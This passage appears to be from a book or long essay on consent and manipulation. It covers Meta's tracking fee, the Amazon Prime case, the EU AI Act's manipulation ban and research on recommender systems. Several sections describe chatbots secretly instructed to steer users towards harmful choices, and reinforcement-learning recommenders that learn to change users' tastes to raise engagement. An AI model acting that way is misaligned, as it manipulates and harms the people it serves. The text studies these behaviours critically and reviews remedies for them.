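When users accept tracking instead of paying Meta's fee, their choice shows only that they prefer tracking to paying that price. Suppose Ines would pay at most €3 a month to avoid tracking, so she accepts it when the alternative costs €7.99 a month. But if she already had an untracked service, she would not give it up for less than €15 a month. If Meta then offered her €7.99 a month for permission to track her, she would refuse. Her attitude to tracking is the same in both cases, but she consents only when she would have to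 pay to avoid it.

In an experiment published in 2013, Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave each shopper one of two gift cards and let them swap it for the other. One card was worth $10 and kept purchases anonymous, while the other was worth $12 and linked purchases to the shopper's name. About half of those who started with the $10 card kept it, giving up $2 for privacy, but only about one in ten of those who started with the $12 card swapped it for the anonymous one. Both groups chose between the same two cards, so the baseline affects what people choose as well as whether a proposal is a threat. A company that sets the baseline therefore can't treat the resulting choices as neutral evidence that the baseline is correct.

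People also favour free options more than the difference in price would explain. In 2007 Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely sold chocolates at a stall, a fine truffle for 15 cents and an ordinary chocolate for one cent. Of the people who took a chocolate, 73 per cent chose the truffle. When the researchers cut both prices by a cent, which made the ordinary chocolate free, only 31 per cent chose the truffle. Meta's users may likewise have avoided the subscription partly because the other option was free, and might have avoided it even at €2. Low uptake is therefore weaker evidence that the price was high or that users love personalised ads.

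The screens introduced in 2026 are a better test of people's preferences, because both versions with ads are free. If the screen describes the options clearly and gives them equal prominence, and most people still choose full personalisation, Meta will have good evidence that they don't mind it much or that they like relevant ads. The earlier uptake mainly reflected reluctance to pay if most people now choose less personalisation. But some people will still tap whichever button gets them to their messages soonest, so the order and wording of the buttons will affect the results.

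### Amazon Prime and consent by design

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over the design of the screens for its Prime subscription. Shoppers could decline Prime at no charge and still buy a book. But the FTC alleged that Amazon made the button for declining hard to find, and that some people who thought they were only completing a purchase also signed up for a membership that renewed automatically.

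Cancelling was allegedly difficult too. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. According to the complaint, a member who had found the start of the process still faced four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel.

Amazon settled in September 2025, days after the trial began, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to provide a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling as easy as joining.

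Someone who accepts Meta's tracking to save €7.99 knows what she is choosing, and the doubt is whether Meta may charge her for refusing. The question of a fair price doesn't arise for someone who joins Amazon Prime by accident, because she pressed a button without agreeing to what Amazon then did. Her later payments are also poor evidence of consent, since a member who pays $14.99 every month looks like a satisfied customer in Amazon's records even if she has twice given up on the third page of the cancellation process.

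## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, prohibits some manipulative systems. Amazon's designers decided where to put the buttons, but an AI system can find out by trial and error what gets people to subscribe, and may settle on a message that nobody at the company wrote or approved.

Suppose the cooking app starts selling a yearly meal plan for €180. A chatbot writes the sales messages, and the software keeps the ones that sell best to each kind of user. After some weeks, the software finds that parents often buy the plan when asked late in the evening whether they want their child to grow up on ready meals. Ines made lentil soup that day, but the question makes her feel guilty and she buys the plan. Nobody at the company knows the message exists. Ines could reasonably complain that the app manipulated her, but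 the company has probably not broken the ban.

### What Article 5(1)(a) prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits anyone from selling, deploying or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if two further conditions are met. First, the techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided. Second, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to them or to others, or be reasonably likely to. The European Commission explains how it interprets each condition in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

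Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example through images that flash past too quickly to notice. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Commission describes manipulative techniques more loosely, as those designed or objectively aimed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases, psychological weaknesses or circumstances. The influence need not be hidden, and the Act's preamble also covers people who notice an attempt to influence them but cannot control or resist it.

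The Commission says the ban can apply even if no human intended to manipulate anyone, although the word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must. A system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people rate it more highly when it uses them. The Commission makes an exception for "merely incidental" manipulation, provided the company has taken suitable precautions. The software kept the message to Ines because it worked, so the message doesn't look incidental.

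Authorities normally judge whether a technique distorts behaviour by its likely effect on an average member of the targeted group, a test that the Commission borrows from consumer law. When a system tailors its influence to individuals, they may consider its effect on a particular person instead. The company's own tests could supply some of the evidence. If, for example, 2 in 100 parents buy the meal plan without the message and 5 in 100 buy it with the message, at least three in five of those who buy after seeing it would not have bought otherwise. But a discount might raise sales just as much without impairing anyone's judgement, so authorities also need evidence of how the message worked.

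The Commission sets a demanding standard for an informed decision, which includes people understanding their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Dougherty's conditions for valid consent already include a rough grasp of the major risks and the alternatives, but few users of recommender systems could describe how those systems affect their behaviour.

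The harm condition excludes most ordinary selling. The European Commission considers physical, psychological and financial harm, and weighs how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. In one of its examples, a well-being chatbot encourages people to exercise without rest or water, which could give some of them heart attacks. In another, a companion app makes users emotionally dependent on it. Losing €180 is unlikely to count as significant harm to Ines. Selling the plan to a million parents would make the harm more significant overall, but the Commission also wants the effect on each person to be material. Consumer law might still apply, because the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices has no such harm condition.

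A harm threshold makes sense in a law with heavy fines, but it has little to do with whether consent is valid. A surgeon who tricks a patient into a beneficial operation has still operated without valid consent.

A companion provision, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. A breach also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but authorities need not show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that rewards a child with digital prizes for climbing higher and higher furniture.

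The EU AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Companies that break them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* indicates that Article 5 now also covers AI-generated child abuse material, but that the manipulation ban still requires both distorted behaviour and significant harm. The Commission instead pursued TikTok's feed under the Digital Services Act, which does not require it to prove manipulation.

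### Persuasion and consent to influence

The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. The European Commission says persuasion is open about its aims, gives people accurate information and leaves them able to evaluate it, though it may also appeal to their emotions. One example is a recommender that uses people's preferences, works transparently and gives them controls. A system is manipulative if it secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. The message to Ines is closer to the shopping example, because the software sends it when parents are most likely to give in and she doesn't know this.

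The Commission adds that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This is a useful warning sign but a poor test, because manipulation can also benefit the person being manipulated. A friend who lies to Ines to stop her from taking up smoking is still manipulating her.

Consent can also make an influence acceptable. The Commission gives the example of a system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language. If the system is open about this and users freely agree to it, the Commission does not consider it manipulative. This is plausible, since people ask hypnotists to help them stop smoking. But the consent has to come before the influence and cover it. If Ines agreed to "personalised offers", she did not permit software to search for whatever makes her feel guilty. And if the app had used guilt to get her agreement, that agreement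 could hardly excuse the app's use of guilt.

### What makes an influence manipulative

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle sorts most accounts of manipulation into three groups, which describe it as bypassing reason, tricking people, or pressuring them.

Taken literally, bypassing reason means producing behaviour without any input from deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The message to Ines doesn't do this, because she reads it, thinks about her child's dinners and decides. Guilt trips and nagging don't either, although they are familiar kinds of manipulation. A looser version of the account, which covers every influence that is not rational, is too broad because it would make it manipulative to show someone a graphic picture of the dangers of smoking or to dress up for a job interview.

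Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a more influential version in 2019. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of, and they think it typically exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Ines can see the message, but she cannot see that the software chose it because parents give in to it late at night. If that makes the influence hidden, the app manipulates her. This account captures what is worrying about software that can identify people's weak moments better than they can, but it has trouble with open manipulation, such as a teenager nagging his parents for a new phone without hiding his aim or his method. *Interpersonal Manipulation* counts hidden influence among the accounts that such counterexamples have refuted.

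On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to have a belief, desire or emotion that falls short of the standards for it. A belief falls short if it is false, and guilt falls short if the person has done nothing wrong. Ines may believe nothing false, but the message tricks her by making her feel guilty when she has just made lentil soup and has little to feel guilty about. Supporters of this account disagree about whose standards count. If a zealot who sincerely thinks all ready meals are shameful sent Ines the same message, he would be manipulating her by objective standards but not by his own.

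The pressure account covers people who are neither tricked nor coerced. In an example from Faden, Beauchamp and Nancy King, a patient takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses. The patient could still refuse, but it would be awkward. Most writers who discuss pressure think it is only one form of manipulation. A single message that Ines can close puts little pressure on her, but the same message every night for a month would be nagging. Noggle has since argued that trickery and pressure both work by inducing mistakes, and that pressure does so by getting people to act against their better judgement. Ines would do this if she thought the plan was a waste of money but bought it to stop feeling guilty.

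Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing someone without caring whether the method reveals reasons to do what the manipulator wants. This describes the company very well, since it told its software to sell meal plans and took no interest in why people bought them. Oddly, though, the definition would also count the company as manipulative if its most successful message had been that the yearly plan costs €40 less than twelve monthly payments. That message would have given Ines a good reason to buy, but the company would have been just as indifferent to whether she had one. It seems better to say that the company is reckless in both cases but manipulates Ines only in the actual one.

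The AI Act's ban fits several of these accounts. Subliminal techniques fit the accounts based on bypassing reason and hidden influence, deceptive techniques fit the account based on trickery, and influences that people notice but cannot resist fit the account based on pressure. The philosopher Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition similarly includes both deception and playing on a supposed weakness. A list like this may be good enough for a law. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who proposes a right against manipulation, argues that an approximate definition will do if it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate.

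The condition about informed decisions does not fit pressure well, though, since parents who finally give in to nagging may know everything relevant about the phone. The European Commission tries to include such cases by referring to "informed and autonomous decisions", but Article 5(1)(a) mentions only informed ones, and the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly. A court could therefore decide that the ban does not cover pressure on a well-informed adult.

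The accounts also disagree about software that changes behaviour without intending anything:

| Account | What it implies for software that only maximises sales |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | It can manipulate people if its messages work without deliberation |
| Hidden influence | It can if people could not easily discover how it influences them, unless someone must have hidden this on purpose |
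| Trickery, by the influencer's standards | It cannot, because it has no view about which beliefs or emotions are faulty |
| Trickery, by objective standards | It can if its messages produce false beliefs or unwarranted emotions, unless someone must have intended this |
| Pressure | It can if it makes refusing hard or awkward, unless the pressure must be deliberate |
| Indifference to reasons | It can, because neither the software nor the company checks whether people have good reasons to buy |

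Some philosophers avoid the problem by holding that software manipulates people only in a looser sense, or that its influence merely resembles manipulation. That may be right as a definition, but a regulator must also consider the incentives a law creates. If the law required intent, a company would be safest if it never looked at what its software had learned. The Commission's view that the effect is enough removes this incentive. It also puts the duty on the company, which could have read the messages before sending them.

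### Nudges and consent

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better, such as placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria. Nudges raise a problem for consent when the choice is whether to permit something. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive than if they hear that 10 per cent die, so a surgeon who wants a patient to agree could mention only the survival figure.

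Defenders of nudging reply that the surgeon has to phrase it one way or the other, and that even if she gives both figures, one must come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a man riding a crowded subway train to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into people, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door. Similarly, some framing is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify choosing a frame because it gets people to agree.

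Writers on nudging commonly require that a nudge be easy to resist, open and compatible with good reasoning. These are sensible rules for governments, but openness, at least, does not settle whether consent is valid. Suppose a doctor takes a frightened patient to a quiet room because patients listen better there. She never learns why he chose that room, but her consent is no less valid. If the doctor instead tells her openly that he will be hurt if she refuses, he hides nothing, but her consent is doubtful if she gives it to spare his feelings.

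Dougherty's rule against relying on consent that results from a breach of duty explains the difference better, because doctors have a duty to help patients reach their own decisions. The quiet room helps with this, and the emotional appeal gets in the way. A surgeon who mentions only the survival figure to get a yes also breaches this duty. Her patient's consent would then be invalid if it resulted from the breach, that is, if he would have refused after hearing both figures. We usually can't tell whether a particular patient would have refused, and it seems harsh to treat every such operation as a wrong. Surgeons can easily avoid the problem by giving both figures.

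Software makes the problem worse because it can learn which framing persuades which people. A hospital's booking system could show each patient whichever accurate figure makes people like her agree. The European Commission points out that under EU consumer law, even accurate information can mislead because of how a trader presents it. Some framing is unavoidable, but the hospital could not use that as a defence, because its software would have selected each frame for its effect.

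### Chatbots with hidden aims

In 2025 Sahand Sabour and colleagues tested how far chatbots with hidden aims could steer people. Their 233 participants discussed financial and emotional decisions with one of three chatbots. The first, a neutral chatbot, was designed to benefit the user. The second was designed to covertly steer the user towards harmful options, and the third had the same design plus a set of psychological tactics. In financial decisions, 36 per cent of those who used the neutral chatbot shifted towards harmful options, compared with 62 per cent for the second and 60 per cent for the third. In emotional decisions, about 13 per cent did so with the neutral chatbot and about 42 per cent with each of the others.

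The participants chose in set scenarios, so they lost no money. The explicit tactics made no noticeable difference. A chatbot with the wrong aim can apparently influence people effectively without being told how, so developers could easily evade a law that only listed forbidden techniques without meaning to.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy. They asked 488 American adults to discuss a topic, such as managing money, with a chatbot secretly instructed to steer them towards a harmful view. Unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, these people had agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers told them afterwards what the chatbot had done.

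All participants used the same chatbot, but 238 of them also saw warnings. After the chatbot's third reply, they saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, each manipulative reply had a label below it that described the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. They could open a reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might affect them and the hidden aim it might serve.

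Participants rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's view, and those with warnings moved 3.3 points, which is 78 per cent less. The researchers had offered people topics on which their first ratings were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people answer again. This would have raised both averages, so it doesn't explain the 12-point difference between them. However, some of the 3.3-point shift may not be due to the chatbot.

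The warnings clearly protected people's beliefs, at least for the few minutes the study covered. It is less clear whether they helped people reason. Because the study had no group that talked to an honest chatbot, we cannot tell whether participants who saw warnings weighed the advice better or simply discounted everything the chatbot told them. They rated its advice as less accurate, less helpful and more biased. About 40 per cent of their messages went along with the chatbot without resistance, and fewer than 5 per cent challenged its motives.

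### Whether disclosure repairs the fault

If manipulation is hidden influence, exposing it should largely end it. Exposure helps less on the other accounts. A warning can correct a false belief, but Ines might still feel guilty after learning that the software chose the message for that effect. Labeling a nagging message doesn't stop the nagging. And if manipulation is indifference to people's reasons, the chatbot in the experiment was as manipulative with the labels as without them, though less successful.

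Different faults may therefore need different remedies. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design framework for AI in virtual and augmented reality, recommends transparency against trickery, a right to refuse or override the system against pressure, and support for people's own deliberation against the bypassing of reason. Disclosure provides only transparency. The Commission likewise thinks that labelling chatbots and fabricated videos reduces the risk of deception, but that the ban may still apply to some labelled systems.

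The same is true of consent. If a salesman admits that his claims about a meal plan are false, he has not deceived a customer who buys it anyway, and her consent may be valid. If he admits that he will keep calling until she buys it, she knows what he is doing, but he is still pressuring her. Disclosure can even add to the pressure. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's bias sometimes felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

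Warning users about these tactics is also difficult in practice. The labels in the experiment were reliable because the researchers had the chatbot choose a tactic before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. When two people tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more than it would have by chance. An outside company therefore could not yet offer trustworthy warnings. The chatbot's operator could, but if it were willing to label the chatbot's guilt trips, it could more easily stop the chatbot from sending them.

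The software in Ines's case contained no plan to make anyone feel guilty, so there would be no plan to display. Its records show only that one message sold more meal plans than the others, and someone at the company would have to read that message to find out why.

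## Systems that change the preferences they serve

The message that sold Ines the meal plan had to work only once, but software that serves her for months can also raise its score by changing what she wants. She needs only one good soup recipe a night, and those are scarce. If she developed a taste for videos of collapsing cakes, which are plentiful, she might watch twenty a night. If the cooking app's software learns to maximise her viewing over a whole year, the viewing it gains by giving her that taste will outweigh any it loses in the few weeks that takes.

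A reinforcement-learning system can learn to change a user's tastes without being programmed to, because it learns how its actions affect later rewards, and changing her tastes can affect those rewards. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) adds that a system can also improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. A system that considers only a user's response to the next video may change her tastes as a side effect, while one that plans further ahead can increase its later rewards by changing them.

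### A reward that depends on the person's state

The usual model for reinforcement learning is a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a fixed function determines the reward. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace the fixed function with a family of functions, one for each state the user may be in. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

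- S, the possible states of the outside world
- Θ, the possible states of the person, including whatever affects her judgements, such as tastes, beliefs and moods
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the reward for that step as the person judges it when she is in state θ

T covers the person as well as the world, so the system's actions can change her. Each reward function scores every step, including steps she would take in a different state. Ines's current reward function can therefore score an evening on which she would be happily watching cakes.

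Suppose the app shows her either a recipe or a cake video on each of two evenings. She starts as a keen cook. A cake video turns her into a cake fan by the next day, and a recipe leaves her a cook or turns her back into one. As a cook, she gives a recipe 5 points and a cake video 2, but as a fan she gives them 1 and 10.

| First and second evening | Total by the cook's preferences | Total by her preferences on each evening | Total by the fan's preferences |
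|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, recipe | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Recipe, cake | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Cake, recipe | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| Cake, cake | 4 | 12 | 20 |

Two evenings of cakes rank last by the cook's preferences and first by the fan's. They also rank first in the middle column, which adds up how much Ines likes each evening at the time. The app gives up 3 points on the first evening and gains 5 on the second, because Ines is a fan by then. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning in effect maximise the middle column, since they count engagement as it happens.

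They also prove a general result for a simple case, in which a person has two possible states, can't return from the second to the first, and responds without any randomness. A system that maximises current satisfaction will move the person into the second state if that state allows a higher average reward and the system plans far enough ahead.

This reasoning assumes that a point means the same to the cook as to the fan, which philosophers and economists dispute. A platform can avoid the dispute by counting minutes instead, but then it no longer measures how much good the videos do her.

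### Simulated users and "safe shifts"

Researchers had already found such strategies in simulations. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a program to recommend political articles to five simulated users, who ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The program made 30 recommendations per session and earned rewards for clicks. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make people keener on their own side. With a left-wing user, the program first tested responses to left-wing and centrist articles. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked but which made the user more partisan. After that, left-wing articles got more clicks than they would have at the start. The program exploited the same effect with every user except the centrist.

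Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". A system exploits it, by their definition, if the system would have learned to recommend something different in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. Recommending right-wing articles to the left-wing user fits this definition, because the articles were of little use to the program except for changing her preferences.

The researchers built the polarising effect into the simulated users, so the simulation is evidence about the program but provides little evidence about people. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) is even weaker evidence that such incentives arise by accident, because the program that moved users' beliefs to the extremes had a reward that favoured polarisation.

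Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested a remedy on simulated users. These users drifted towards tastes that the feed made convenient, and some tastes made their choices more predictable. The researchers penalised the recommender for departing from "safe shifts", which they defined by two benchmarks: the tastes a user started with, and the tastes she would develop if the feed were random, a stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised system had to choose items that the user would value by both benchmarks as well as by her current tastes.

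| | One step ahead | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by almost a third, but left users with items that were worthless or worse by the tastes they would otherwise have had. The penalty reversed this. The researchers describe the loss of engagement as slight, although it fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. A company that now plans only one step ahead would lose about 8 per cent of its engagement, which is easier to accept.

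The researchers designed the setting behind these figures so that a system would gain by shifting tastes, and they note that real platforms may differ. They also knew the simulated users' true tastes, but the penalised system still did better when a model had to infer tastes from choices. A bigger problem is that the benchmark is a random feed, which is a strange substitute for life without a feed. Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking, because the penalty would discourage changes that some users welcome.

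The 2024 paper on DR-MDPs treats "natural" preference changes as only one possible benchmark and criticizes it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) extends the concern about changing preferences to assistants that learn one person's preferences in detail. It warns of "preference laundering", in which the system's own objectives gradually become the user's wishes. Experiments on real feeds have mostly measured how people react to particular items, so they don't show how often this happens.

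### Whose preferences should count

One could require a system to serve the preferences a person has at the start. This requirement rules out the cakes in the two-evening example, but it also holds people to views they would otherwise outgrow. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging those patterns.

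Serving someone's initial preferences can even cause him to lose them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant serving this ambition urges him to write poetry. He comes to hate it, but the assistant keeps urging him because he should continue according to his original preferences.

Serving a person's final preferences permits much more. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than repeatedly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. Judged by her final preferences, the assistant has done perfectly, although the Alice who made the request might be horrified. The common practice of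 training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this standard.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. Planning only one step ahead removes some incentives but creates others, since clickbait gets a good response at once and users stop trusting the platform only later. Using the preferences a person would have developed without the system gives up any chance of improving on them, and still makes Derek a poet. Forbidding any departure from that natural development leaves the system with almost nothing to do. Giving priority to one set of preferences, such as those the person would have if fully informed, means someone has to choose the set. Several of these standards also require someone to decide what counts as the system doing nothing, which is far from obvious for a feed.

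The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, lets the system follow a plan only if the person would rate it at least as highly as inaction in every state they could reach. Among the plans that pass, the system must choose one for which no other passing plan is rated higher in one state without being rated lower in another. If inaction means that Ines's app keeps showing recipes, the cook gives inaction 10 points and every plan that includes a cake fewer, so the app must leave things as they are. Suppose the app could also offer a baking lesson that both the cook and the fan rate at 6. Two lessons would score 12 with each of them, so the app should offer two.

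This is a good rule when all the possible versions of a person agree. But each version has a veto, including those who will never exist. If the app could turn Ines into someone who hated baking lessons, that possible person could block the lessons. Carroll and colleagues admit that in many settings inaction may be the only choice that qualifies. They conclude that each of the eight standards either permits influence people wouldn't want or forbids too much.

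They also argue that no formula of this kind works in every case. Suppose a feed can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He now gives this −100 points, but as a conspiracy theorist he would give further videos of that kind 100. Now suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired she gives the nudge −100, but once energised she gives it 100. Many people would stop the feed and allow the trainer, but the two cases are mathematically identical, so a formula that uses only the scores must treat them alike. To treat them differently, we need other facts, such as whether the videos are true and whether Diana asked for a trainer.

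### Permission to change a taste

People often arrange to change their own tastes. Suppose Ines finds opera tedious but suspects she is missing something, so she takes a twelve-week course to learn to like it. The teacher chooses recordings that tend to win beginners over, and by spring Ines looks forward to them. The teacher plainly did not wrong her. The cooking app also gave her a new taste by choosing what to show her, but it is much less clear that the company did not wrong her.

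Ines gave the teacher permission to do this. She knew which taste the course was meant to produce, roughly how it would work and when it would end. After the twelve weeks, she can find out whether she still wants to listen when nobody else is choosing the music. When she joined an app to look up recipes, she did not agree to have her tastes changed, and the app's feed never ends.

Someone might object that she could not understand what she was agreeing to, since she had never loved opera. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses larger choices of this kind, such as whether to have a child, in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Nobody can know what having a child will be like before doing it, and it also changes what a person cares about. A prospective parent therefore can't choose just by imagining how much they will like it. Paul suggests that they can ask instead whether they want to discover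 who they would become.

Consent to such a change still seems possible. On Bromwich and Millum's account, Ines must know that she is permitting the teacher to try to change her taste, and she does. Dougherty also requires a rough grasp of the major risks. Ines can get that by asking opera lovers how much time and money they spend on it, so she lacks only knowledge of how loving opera feels.

Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that we make such choices by taking a weighted average of the judgements of our earlier and later selves. In the case of the two evenings, recipes score 10, because Ines stays a cook throughout. Cakes score 4 with the cook and 20 with the fan she becomes, which averages 12 if both count equally. Recipes score higher only if the cook gets more than five-eighths of the weight. This method is reasonable for someone deciding about her own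 life, but it is a bad rule for the app, which could always make cakes score higher by making the later Ines fonder of them.

### Sour grapes

A system can also improve its results by lowering what people hope for. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes declares them sour. The philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences that have adjusted to what is available "adaptive preferences". His chapter *Sour grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, asks why anyone should judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies such preferences. Keeping the grapes from the fox doesn't frustrate him, but only because he stopped wanting them when he believed he couldn't have them. Similarly, if the cooking app dropped long recipes because they were expensive to film, and Ines then stopped wanting them, its records would show a contented user.

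Elster does not object to every adjustment of preferences. He thinks autonomy is compatible with what he calls character planning, as when a runner with a ruined knee deliberately takes up swimming and learns to love it. But it is hard to say how the swimmer differs from the fox. Unconscious adjustment does not seem enough to explain the difference. Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that people also come to want food and sleep without deciding to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy.

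Colburn's own answer is that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that their explanation is necessarily hidden from the person who has them. If the fox admitted that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on believing they were sour. The swimmer's preference isn't adaptive on this account, because she knows why she swims.

Ines's taste for opera clearly resembles the swimmer's. Her taste for cakes is harder to classify. She doesn't know that the app cultivated it, but she could find out and keep watching with the same pleasure. The influence is therefore undisclosed but not covert in Colburn's strict sense, and the better complaint against the company is that it never asked her.

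### Asking people what they want to want

Ashton and Franklin think a recommender should learn people's meta-preferences, which are much like Frankfurt's second-order desires. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on the food. A recommender that slowly changed this person's taste would help them. The same change might not help someone content to dislike mushrooms, even if both people clicked on the same recipes. Knowing what caused a change is therefore not enough to tell whether it was welcome.

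How a system changes a preference matters too. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "preference-change preferences" for people's views about how their preferences should form. The mushroom-hater might be happy to acquire the taste from a month of good mushroom risottos but object to acquiring it from subliminal pictures of mushrooms.

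A DR-MDP can't represent such views directly, because its reward functions score the system's actions and their results in the world but not changes in the person. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding scores for those changes. Suppose that Ines, as a cook, deducts 3 points if the app changes her taste without asking. Two evenings of cakes then total 9 by her preferences at the time, which is less than the 10 for the recipes. She would presumably add points for the opera course.

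Ashton and Franklin want systems to ask for "preference-change consent" before making a recommendation that would change someone's preferences. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about a film's content. The comparison works less well for a feed, because a single cake video changes almost nothing. A question before every video would soon be as useless as the terms of service. It would be better to ask Ines once whether she wants the app to encourage a taste for these videos. Ashton and Franklin also suggest showing people what the system has inferred about them, so that someone listed as liking 1970s musicals can say whether that is right.

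Serving meta-preferences can also go wrong. Colburn recounts Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be rid of such disobedient desires. A system that served her meta-preference would help her suppress the one sign of independence in the story. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, but this woman's meta-preference is strong.

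Ashton and Franklin admit another weakness. A recommender could aim to change people's meta-preferences and then change their preferences with permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how hard they would be to change.

### Endorsement after the change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems will inevitably change people's preferences, and propose limits on how they do so. They think that ParetoUD would too often recommend inaction. They distinguish several layers of preference, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. On their proposal, a system tries to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, subject to five conditions:

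- Coherence: the system should not set her layers of preference against one another.
- Reflective endorsement: she should approve of the path afterwards.
- Bounded influence: the system should not change her too much or too fast.
- Epistemic integrity: it should not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences.
- Empowerment: it should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

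The endorsement condition has a simple form:

D(τ; θ_T) < ε

Here τ is the whole path, θ_T is the person's state at the end of it, and D measures how much she would then prefer some readily available alternative. ε is the amount of regret the designers will tolerate. The condition is attractive because people often come to value what they once resisted, such as piano lessons. But successful indoctrination also produces endorsement. A recruit who leaves a cult's training camp devoted to its leader may approve of every hour there, just as Beth approved of the devotion to philosophy that brainwashers had given her.

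The two evenings show what the condition rewards. Let regret be the gap between the score of the path Ines took and the score of the best available path, both by the preferences she ends up with:

| First and second evening | She ends as | Score of this path | Best available score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, recipe | Cook | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Recipe, cake | Fan | 11 | 20 | 9 |
| Cake, recipe | Cook | 7 | 10 | 3 |
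| Cake, cake | Fan | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Leaving Ines alone and converting her completely satisfy the condition equally well, and only the mixed paths violate it. If the app has already shown her cakes on the first evening, it can eliminate her regret by showing her more on the second. So once a system has started to change someone, this condition favours completing the change.

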